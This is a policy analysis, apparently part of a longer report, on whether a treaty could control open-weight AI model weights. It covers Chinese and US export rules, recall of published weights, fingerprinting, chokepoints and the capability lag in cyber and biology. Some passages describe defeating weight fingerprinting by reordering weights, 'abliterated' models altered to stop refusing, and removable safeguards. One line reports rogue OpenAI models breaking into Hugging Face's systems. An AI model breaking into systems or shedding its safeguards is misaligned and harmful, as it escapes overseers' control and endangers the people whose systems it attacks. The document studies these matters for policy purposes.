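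The automatic licence covers only the restricted part of the catalogue. The draft would prohibit exports of some other AI technology outright, leaving no legal route for its open release. The ban covers large models trained on "core data", meaning data whose leak Chinese law treats as a particularly serious threat to security or the economy. It also covers AI for generating malicious code and getting past defences, above set performance levels, and advanced agents for defence or core government systems. A developer could not avoid these bans by offering the weights to everyone, though Colville reads the public-domain exclusion as covering prohibited technology that is already public.

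For a lower category called "important data", the draft would require a licence regardless of model size. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists two exceptions. One is for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other is for models in which such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if they also meet conditions such as not reproducing that data. The 4E091 text had nothing like this. A rule based on training data can cover a small, sensitive model, but someone with only the weights would struggle to tell whether the rule applies.

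### What binds Chinese developers now

Only the announcement's registration requirement is in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement also covers exports already under way, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim system.

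The thresholds, the prohibitions, the exclusion for public technology and the automatic licence are still proposals. Comments were due by 15 November. On 20 November, Akin said it was still unsettled what the controls would cover and which activities companies must register. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the proposed exclusions and easier procedures as already in force.

It is unclear whether a developer must register an open release today. Companies must register when they:

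- transfer ownership of a technology abroad;
- license Chinese technology for use abroad;
- come under foreign ownership or control, or move the technology to a foreign owner;
- do anything else the ministry specifies.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing a model's weights as an example of the second. An open-weight release comes with a licence that lets foreigners use the model, so it arguably fits. The registration form has fields for the recipient and the end use, which a developer cannot fill in for a public upload. But it also has one for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. A cautious developer would probably register, which would give the ministry a record of new releases before it decides on the final rules.

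### Four models under both texts

The four models below illustrate how the texts would apply. Kimi K3 is real, and the other three are invented. Suppose that a Chinese company made all four on advanced chips covered by US export law, so that the US entry could reach them too, and that 4E091 were still in force.

| Model | US entry 4E091 | China's draft catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, published, at most about 2 × 10^25 operations | Exempt: below 10^26, and published | Above 2 trillion parameters, but its public weights are exempt |
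| Unpublished successor, 3 trillion parameters, 5 × 10^25 operations | Exempt: below 10^26 | Ordinary licence for a private sale abroad, automatic licence for an open release |
| Closed model, 1 trillion parameters, 1.5 × 10^26 operations | Licence needed, unless M is above 1.5 × 10^26 | Licence needed, whatever others have published |
| Private derivative of Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters, 10^24 further operations | Exempt: total below 10^26 | Licence probably needed |

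The difference in coverage is clearest for the successor, which China would control because of its size but the United States would not, even though it might be among the most capable models anyone could download. If its developer trained it with 2 × 10^26 operations instead, the US entry would also apply, and the company would need a US licence to sell the weights privately in a third country. Publishing the weights would remove that requirement. In China, publishing them would require an automatic licence instead of an ordinary one, and the weights would be exempt there too after release.

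With M at its present level, both texts require a licence for the closed model. If another developer then published a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to match, the sliding threshold would remove the US requirement, but the Chinese one would remain. The US approach avoids controlling a model when an equally good substitute is freely available. The Chinese approach makes more sense if the aim is also to protect valuable technology from competitors, which ChinaTalk thinks is the main purpose of the entry on large models. A company's training methods can be worth protecting even when a rival has published a better model.

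A derivative of Kimi K3 whose own weights are not public is the least certain case. It has as many parameters as Kimi K3, so it meets the size test. On a plain reading, a Chinese company that gave Kimi K3 even a small amount of further training would need a licence to sell the result abroad. That would be strange, because a foreign company could download Kimi K3 and do the same training itself. The American allowance for derivatives was meant to prevent this kind of problem, and a treaty that exempts published weights would need a similar allowance.

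### Hosted models

Neither text restricts hosted access. The Bureau stated that its 2025 rule did not newly restrict the use of models through apps or programming interfaces, and China's ministry has said the same of its draft, as Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. By contrast, the June 2026 directive required Anthropic to get licences for foreign users of its hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It applied even to foreigners living in the United States, whereas 4E091 had made an exception for foreign staff of American companies. The US government placed a stricter condition on using these two closed models than 4E091 would have placed on publishing the weights of any model. The directive may have been easier to enforce, since one company could carry it out, but it did not cover the open-weight models that foreign users could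 use instead.

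## What can be controlled after weights are published?

To recall a published model, an authority would have to find and delete every copy of its weights. The hosting site holds one copy and may have a record of which accounts downloaded others, but not of what happened to those copies afterward. A user may have saved the file on a company server or a backup disk, or posted it on another public site, known as a mirror. Users can also share it through BitTorrent, which passes pieces of a file directly between their computers, so there is no central copy to delete.

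Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Many were probably repeat downloads by automated systems, but even one lasting copy per thousand downloads would mean a million copies.

Many holders also change the file. Qwen is the base for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, and the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on it. Other derivatives are made to remove safeguards. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests. An order to delete a specific file would not cover any of these derivatives.

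### Three models that stayed in circulation

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models whose weights it gave only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but within two weeks of the leak a programmer had released software that ran the smallest model on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had trained a derivative called Alpaca. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

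Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users who had already saved the weights uploaded them again. The original release had a permissive licence, so Microsoft probably had no legal way to stop them.

An anonymous account posted the third model, Miqu, on Hugging Face in January 2024. The chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, said that it was an old Mistral model retrained from Llama 2 and that a customer's employee had leaked it. He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, and didn't demand the model's removal. The leaked file was a compressed version, which users soon converted back to a standard format and merged with other models.

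No government tried hard to suppress any of these models, so these cases don't show how much a determined government could achieve. Platforms keep known images of child abuse off the main public sites, mostly by matching uploads against a database. A similar effort could make a listed model inconvenient to find, but it would do little against someone who already has a copy.

### Recognising a listed model

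The simplest way to identify a weights file is a hash, a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single number in a file produces a completely different one. A hosting site could check every upload against a list of hashes with very little computation. But the check fails if someone compresses the model, trains it a little further or saves it in another format. A hash of Mistral's original file would not have matched even the first leaked copy of Miqu.

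A second method compares the weights themselves. Further training usually changes them only slightly, so a derivative still resembles its parent, while two models trained separately from random starting points do not resemble each other. Someone who wants to hide the resemblance can reorder the weights without changing what the model does. For example, a simple part of a network might compute y = W₂ f(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and f is a function applied separately to each intermediate number. If P reorders those intermediate numbers, W₂Pᵀ f(PW₁x) gives the same y, because Pᵀ undoes P. Every row of W₁ may now be in a different place, so a direct comparison finds nothing in common. An examiner can still compare the models by measuring features that reordering does not change, or by searching for the order in which their weights match best.

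In July 2025, an anonymous group compared how widely the weights vary from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu Pro and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied building on a rival's model, and its defenders objected that the same measure gave high scores for models with no known connection. A treaty body would need to know how often unrelated models score that high before accusing anyone.

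The third method tests behaviour. An examiner puts the same questions to two models and compares the answers, or the developer trains the model before release to give a secret response to an odd phrase. This works when someone else is running the model and the examiner can't see the file, but whoever runs the model can interfere, for example by filtering out suspicious questions. In 2025, researchers attacked ten published fingerprinting schemes and defeated all of them while keeping the models useful.

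The table gives the general pattern of results from research on language models. Individual techniques vary a good deal.

| What someone did to the model | File hash | Comparison of weights | Tests of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed it by rounding the weights | No match | Usually matches | Usually matches, less so after heavy compression |
| Trained it further | No match | Usually matches, less so after very long training | Often matches, but secret responses can fade |
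| Merged it with another model | No match | Weaker match as its share of the mixture falls | Varies |
| Disguised it deliberately | No match | Survives simple reordering, but not every attack | Often fails |
| Trained a new model on its answers | No match | No match | May match |

The last row describes distillation, which copies a model's behaviour without copying its weights. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling US models on a large scale. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 performs. Even if the accusation is right, Kimi K3 contains none of the American weights, so a list of weights would cover it only if the drafters extended the list to models trained on a listed model's answers.

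Comparing weights is therefore the most useful method for a hosting site or a court, because both can obtain the whole file. This method doesn't help locate a copy that nobody has reported.

### Control at the hosting site

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints, or places that many users have to pass through. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* suggests testing any such control by asking whether it limits the capability itself or only determines who can get it easily.

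Controls on hosting sites have some value because they make access harder, but they don't reach copies held elsewhere. If Hugging Face removed a listed model and blocked recognisable derivatives, casual users would probably turn to something else. The removal would not affect private copies, copies shared over BitTorrent, or sites in countries outside the treaty.

In September 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). "Hosting" could mean storing files for download, as Hugging Face does, or running a model for customers, as cloud companies do. An order that covered only running models would not restrict downloads.

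Sharma doubts that the United States could lawfully ban downloads. She points out that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchasing. The defence budget bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. US sanctions law generally exempts "informational materials", and two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether weights qualify.

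### Cloud providers and large clusters

Running a large model takes more hardware than most people own, so many users rent hardware from cloud providers. A provider knows who pays for an account and how many chips the customer uses. It may not know what the customer is running, and to find out it would have to inspect customers' files or rely on their declarations. The United States proposed requiring cloud companies to report certain foreign customers, but the proposal never took effect.

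The current US approach controls the chips. The rule that rescinded 4E091 has been in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a company to have a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre if the company knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Data centres that share work over a network count together towards the threshold. The Vanguard USA puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

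The licence requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chip exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

The rule fits its declared purpose, which is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026). It would miss a great deal as a control on published weights. At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the threshold is an obstacle to training a frontier model. But the same chips could perform 10^24 operations of further training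 on an existing model in less than six weeks. They also have enough memory to run more than a dozen copies of Kimi K3 at one byte per weight.

The rule does not cover a criminal group in Europe or an American company of any size, because neither is headquartered in a listed country. A treaty could extend the checks to large customers of any nationality. That would still leave out small models run on personal computers and anyone who already owns enough chips.

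Controlling remote access to computing also raises a legal difficulty, because BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one. A treaty that depended on this control would need each member to have clear authority over computing services.

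### Companies that offer the model to others

Most people who use an open-weight model do so through an app or paid service that runs it for them, without downloading it. Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review. Requests on such a platform go through companies that could keep records, refuse some uses or cut off a customer. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to act on misuse, and opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

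Regulating deployers is the strongest remaining control over ordinary commercial use. A regulator can identify and locate a deployer, which has revenue to lose, so it can impose duties on the deployer and check that it complies. The EU can already act on some models placed on its market.

Users can escape rules for deployers by running open-weight models themselves. After rogue OpenAI models broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to study the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware. Uren points out that this also kept its sensitive data in-house. Hugging Face had a good reason to avoid a hosted service, but an attacker could do the same. Rules for deployers would therefore cover most users but miss many of the people who most worry a treaty's drafters.

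Stricter customer checks for everyone would not solve this. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to verify their users, and would still do little about domestic misuse.

### Developers under sanctions

A government can also put pressure on the developer. Companies on the US Entity List need a licence to obtain goods and technology covered by US export law, and officials presume they should refuse it (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). By June 2026, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In July, after Kimi K3 was announced, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent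 said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

By November the Commerce Department had listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba over suspected chip smuggling, which Alibaba denied. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* describes the listing as possibly the first use of this power against part of the company. The listing did not affect Alibaba's published models.

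Putting a developer on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to get chips for its next model, but would not stop Americans from downloading weights it had already published, because published technology is outside the export rules. The effect on chips may matter more than access to published weights. Sharma argues that countries using Chinese models depend less on the weights they have than on the next release, which they must get from the supplier. The listing would do less harm to a developer that had enough domestic chips.

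Financial sanctions could also affect a published model through its licence. Kimi K3's terms require large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, the largest US hosts probably couldn't sign one and would have no permission to offer the model. GLM 5.2's standard permissive licence has no such condition, so sanctions on Z.ai would not have this effect.

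Named lists also give companies a reason to act through a different name. OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all three of which are on a Pentagon list of firms with suspected military ties. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* notes that this was legal because the restrictions did not extend to subsidiaries. And a sanctions list has no effect on someone who has already downloaded the weights and never deals with the developer.

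### Banning uses instead of listing models

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers another approach by basing its ban on intended purpose, whether or not a chemical is in the schedules. Article II defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except those intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

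Chlorine isn't on any schedule, since cities need it to treat water, but under the criterion, filling a bomb with it makes it a chemical weapon. International investigators concluded that Syrian forces dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. The same year, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, a type the schedules did not yet include. Because of the criterion, the convention already prohibited both attacks.

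A treaty on AI could adopt the same structure. It could forbid its members to use any model's weights for specified purposes, such as designing biological weapons or attacking hospitals' computer systems, and require them to make such uses a crime. The ban would apply to closed models, old open models and derivatives. Nobody would need to decide whether a derivative was still the listed model, or to update the list after each release. The ban would not cover people who held the weights for ordinary purposes.

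The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, in force since 2004, is a partial precedent for controlling software, though neither China nor Russia has joined it. Article 6 requires members to criminalise making or distributing programs designed or adapted primarily to commit certain computer crimes, when the person intends that use. It exempts authorised security testing. Article 6 could cover a model deliberately retrained to break into networks, but it would not cover a general-purpose model.

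Intent is hard to prove. An inspector who finds 50 tonnes of a nerve-agent precursor at a small dye works can ask why the business needs so much, but can infer little about someone's purpose from how many copies of a weights file they hold. The nearest substitutes for quantity as evidence are the kind of further training someone has done and the number of chips they use. Having an abliterated model is only weak evidence of harmful intent, because defenders also need models that will handle attack code, as Hugging Face's experience showed.

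Detecting misuse depends heavily on where the model runs. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and CBS News attributes this partly to the company's oversight of its closed system. A company running an open-weight model for customers could also keep records of their requests. If someone runs the model privately, no outsider sees the requests, and an authority would have to rely on informants, intelligence, seized computers or the damage itself.

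Even after an attack, investigators may not be able to tell which model was used. Hugging Face reconstructed its July intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events, but such logs mainly record what an attacker did, and several models could have written the same commands. A ban on use could be enforced without identifying the model if investigators could identify the attacker. Existing treaties already prohibit the use of chemical and biological weapons, whatever software helped to plan it, so the new ban would add most where no such treaty applies.

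## How much capability is already public, and how fast is it rising?

The capability floor is the most anyone can do with already published weights. A list of controlled weights can restrict access only to capabilities above that floor.

The floor is hard to state as a single level. It is higher for a company that can rent a rack of chips than for someone with a laptop, and open-weight models may be close to the best closed models in one field and well behind in another. Researchers therefore usually measure the open-weight lag, which is the number of months between the release of the best open-weight model and the release of a closed model that performs about as well. The lag is roughly how long a control on closed weights alone could delay the spread of a new capability.

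### Four months or six?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the world's best models, using its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated both models' scores each time. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. The average lag was four months.

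That rule favors open models, since one that loses 19 trials out of 20 still counts as level. When the researchers required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. They also measured the gap in points, which doesn't require such a rule. The best model led by 8 points on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

Six months is probably a better estimate of the typical lag in this period than four, because it fits the 8-point gap better. Epoch has estimated elsewhere that the frontier, meaning the best score of any model, rises by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, it rises about 5 points in four months (15 × 4/12) and 7 to 7.5 in six.

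Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025 with a score of 150.0, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026 with 158.2. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, also released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on this index, slightly above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released five months earlier.

### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was about two months behind the frontier according to DeepSeek's own results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, estimated that it was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

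CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task by finding the values that best fit all the test results. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a certain task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

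The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, for a public test but not for one they have never seen. CAISI had also fixed its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Epoch acknowledges the same problem with its own index and says its estimate may understate the gap because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

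The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when it was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was released 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model catches up, while Epoch's daily average also includes the wait for the next release.

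All of these estimates count from the date a closed model becomes public. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same level earlier with private models. A treaty that controlled weights from the end of training would also cover that earlier period, when few people know of the capability and theft could do the most damage.

### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyber skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for people with some technical background to problems for experts with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

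AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack on their own. The test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker who already has access must complete 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

AISI puts the two Chinese models' lag at four to seven months, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the long attack than this suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even when new. AISI gives less weight to the long attacks because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. It also warns against generalising from its cyber results to other capabilities.

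Kimi K3 raised the level of publicly available capability again a few weeks later. It reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so that result is evidence about small, poorly protected networks, not well-defended ones such as a bank's. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for about 20.

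By October, GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared it with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. The index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, which Epoch AI says mostly measure how well a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The index is therefore a better guide to that skill than to the ability to carry out a whole attack.

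Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The code for such fixes can become public before users receive the update. Working from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but the target was real software that many people use.

### Biology

The biological evidence is harder to interpret. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered a set of sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI scored compliance and the amount of relevant detail, but not correctness, so a detailed but wrong answer could score highly. The result is therefore useful evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards, but little evidence of how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

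Science exams suggest that the gap in knowledge is small. On olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. On GPQA Diamond they scored 91.4% and 92.9%. A separate AISI report found that frontier models, not specifically open-weight ones, outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. Concluding from a six-month lag that open models can now do the same would be the kind of inference from one field to another that AISI cautions against.

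The more serious uncertainty is what happens after the model answers. In the cyber tests, the model carries out the attack, so the test resembles the harmful act. In biology, a person still has to obtain materials and get living organisms to behave as the instructions say. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which covers an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports the argument that there are much higher practical barriers to making biological or nuclear weapons than to attacking software. That is probably true, but it doesn't show how far a model lowers those barriers. These exam scores and refusal rates can't replace a test that compares laboratory work by novices with and without an open-weight model.

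A treaty drafter can therefore estimate roughly when a given level of cyber capability becomes public. These results don't support an equally precise estimate for biology, which is a reason to set separate thresholds for the two.

### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

| Measured by | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
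| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3 | 95 days at release |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long cyberattack | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber, mainly exploits | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's figure for the lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. AISI found that the lag in cyber skills shrank; it had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The longer lag for GLM-5.3 in October doesn't prove that the cyber gap widened again, because Epoch and AISI used different tests.

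The lag may well grow in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, suggests it could reach up to nine months for Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, because tighter rules on renting chips abroad have reportedly led Z.ai to postpone releases and American developers have made their models harder to distil. This forecast is based largely on press reports, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days. But that is weak evidence against the forecast, because the model may have had most of its training before the chip rules tightened.

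If open models stay six months behind the frontier, the floor of public capability rises as fast as the frontier does. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 sixteen months later, a rise of about 14 points a year. The rate over shorter periods varies a good deal because it depends on when strong models are released.

### Why the floor rises without new releases

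A published model can become more capable after its release as people learn to get more out of it, and further training can add a lot. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the base weights of DeepSeek-V3, which were already public. The May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.2 on Epoch's index, 9 points more than those base weights, though Epoch estimates that its total training compute was only about a fifth higher. Anyone with the weights, enough chips and the right methods could have attempted the same work. A test of DeepSeek-V3 on the day of its release would have missed most of this potential.

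Giving a model more time to work can also help, without any change to its weights. Lyptus Research measured how long a cyber task a model can complete, in terms of the time a human would need. When it raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens (pieces of text) to ten million, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, but users of an open model can raise the limit too. Better tools, such as a program that lets the model run code, read the error and try again, have a similar effect.

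As computing gets cheaper, an attacker can buy more attempts with the same money. Suppose that Kimi K3 has a one in ten chance of completing the simulated attack and that each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 90% at 22 attempts. AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 22 runs at that price would cost about $1,000. Failed attempts on a real network could alert its defenders, so the calculation applies better to work an attacker can do in private, such as building an exploit.

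Published estimates of how much capability is already public also tend to be a little low, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models it tested, and CAISI left in place the safeguards that users can remove. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks.

### What holds the floor down

The main obstacle is memory. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the chips' fast memory. Compressed to 4 bits, or half a byte, each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 44 of them. Even an ordinary server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, would be too small, with a total of about 1.1 terabytes.

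Kimi K3's mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but saves little memory, because each piece of text may need a different part of the network. A user could keep the weights on a disk and load them as needed, but the model would run very slowly. @IT describes running Kimi K3 locally as unrealistic.

Few individuals can run such a model at home, but many can rent the hardware. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence allows a company to do this for internal use. Others can pay a host to run the model for them, but the host could notice misuse, so someone who must hide from every supplier has less capability available than an ordinary customer.

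Smaller models bring similar abilities to personal computers after a further delay. Alibaba has published a model with 27 billion weights alongside its 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen 3.8 Max. At 4 bits each, the smaller model's weights take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year. If that still holds, hardware requirements keep a capability off personal computers for at most about a year after it first appears in a closed model.

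Chip controls could lengthen these delays but could not keep a capability scarce permanently, because someone may later publish a smaller model with the same capability.

### Marginal risk

The existence of a floor changes how to judge the next release. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines. They proposed that an assessor should:

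- identify the specific threat;
- establish how large the risk already is, and what defences exist;
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
- ask how easily defenders could respond;
- state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied this scheme to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found the research too incomplete to establish the marginal risk in most cases. Some studies had shown that a model would give dangerous information but had not checked whether the same information was easy to find online.

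The marginal risk argument is strong for weights, because blocking a model that is no more dangerous than one already on Hugging Face would deprive its users of the benefits and protect nobody. The US Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned similarly when it exempted closed models weaker than the best published one. Marginal risk also depends on when a capability becomes openly available. AISI describes the lag before that happens as a chance for defenders to prepare, so a capability released openly after six months of repairs may do less harm than it would have on the first day.

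The result depends heavily on which models an assessor uses for comparison. Kimi K3 added noticeable cyber capability compared with GLM-5.2, but no raw skill compared with closed models, four of which had already completed the simulated attack. But the public versions of closed models come with safeguards that their developers can maintain, so an open release can still be harmful even if a stronger closed model exists.

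Assessors who judge each release by its marginal risk can also end up allowing a large increase in risk through many small ones, because each release they permit becomes part of the baseline for the next. Five open-weight models on Epoch's index show how this could happen.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, July version | July 2025 | 145.81 | |
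| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.46 | 0.65 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.22 | 1.76 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.94 | 1.72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.60 | 1.66 |

A rule that allowed any release within 2 points of the best published model would have allowed all of these. Together they raised the score by 5.8 points in nine months, nearly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Each increase was also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from 148.4 to 159.3. An assessor who required clear proof that a model was more capable than its predecessor might never have found it. Any legal threshold tied to the best published model can rise through small increases like these.

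One remedy is to measure every release against a fixed baseline, such as the models available on the day the treaty was signed. Another is to set an absolute limit on particular dangerous abilities, and testing a model's worst-case misuse directly would help show whether it exceeds that limit. But a fixed standard makes less sense as publicly available models become more capable. If a country outside the treaty published a model above the limit, members would still have to block equally capable models of their own, even though anyone could download the foreign one.

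Marginal risk works best as a test when a single government is deciding on a single release, because that government can't stop developers elsewhere from publishing similar models. If the main AI powers joined a treaty, they could agree that none of their developers would publish the next, more capable model. Whether someone else would publish it anyway would then depend on who had joined and whether they complied. Members would therefore have good reason to judge the whole series of releases together, and to use the marginal test only for models from outside the treaty and those published before it.

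## Could a treaty list weights only before release?

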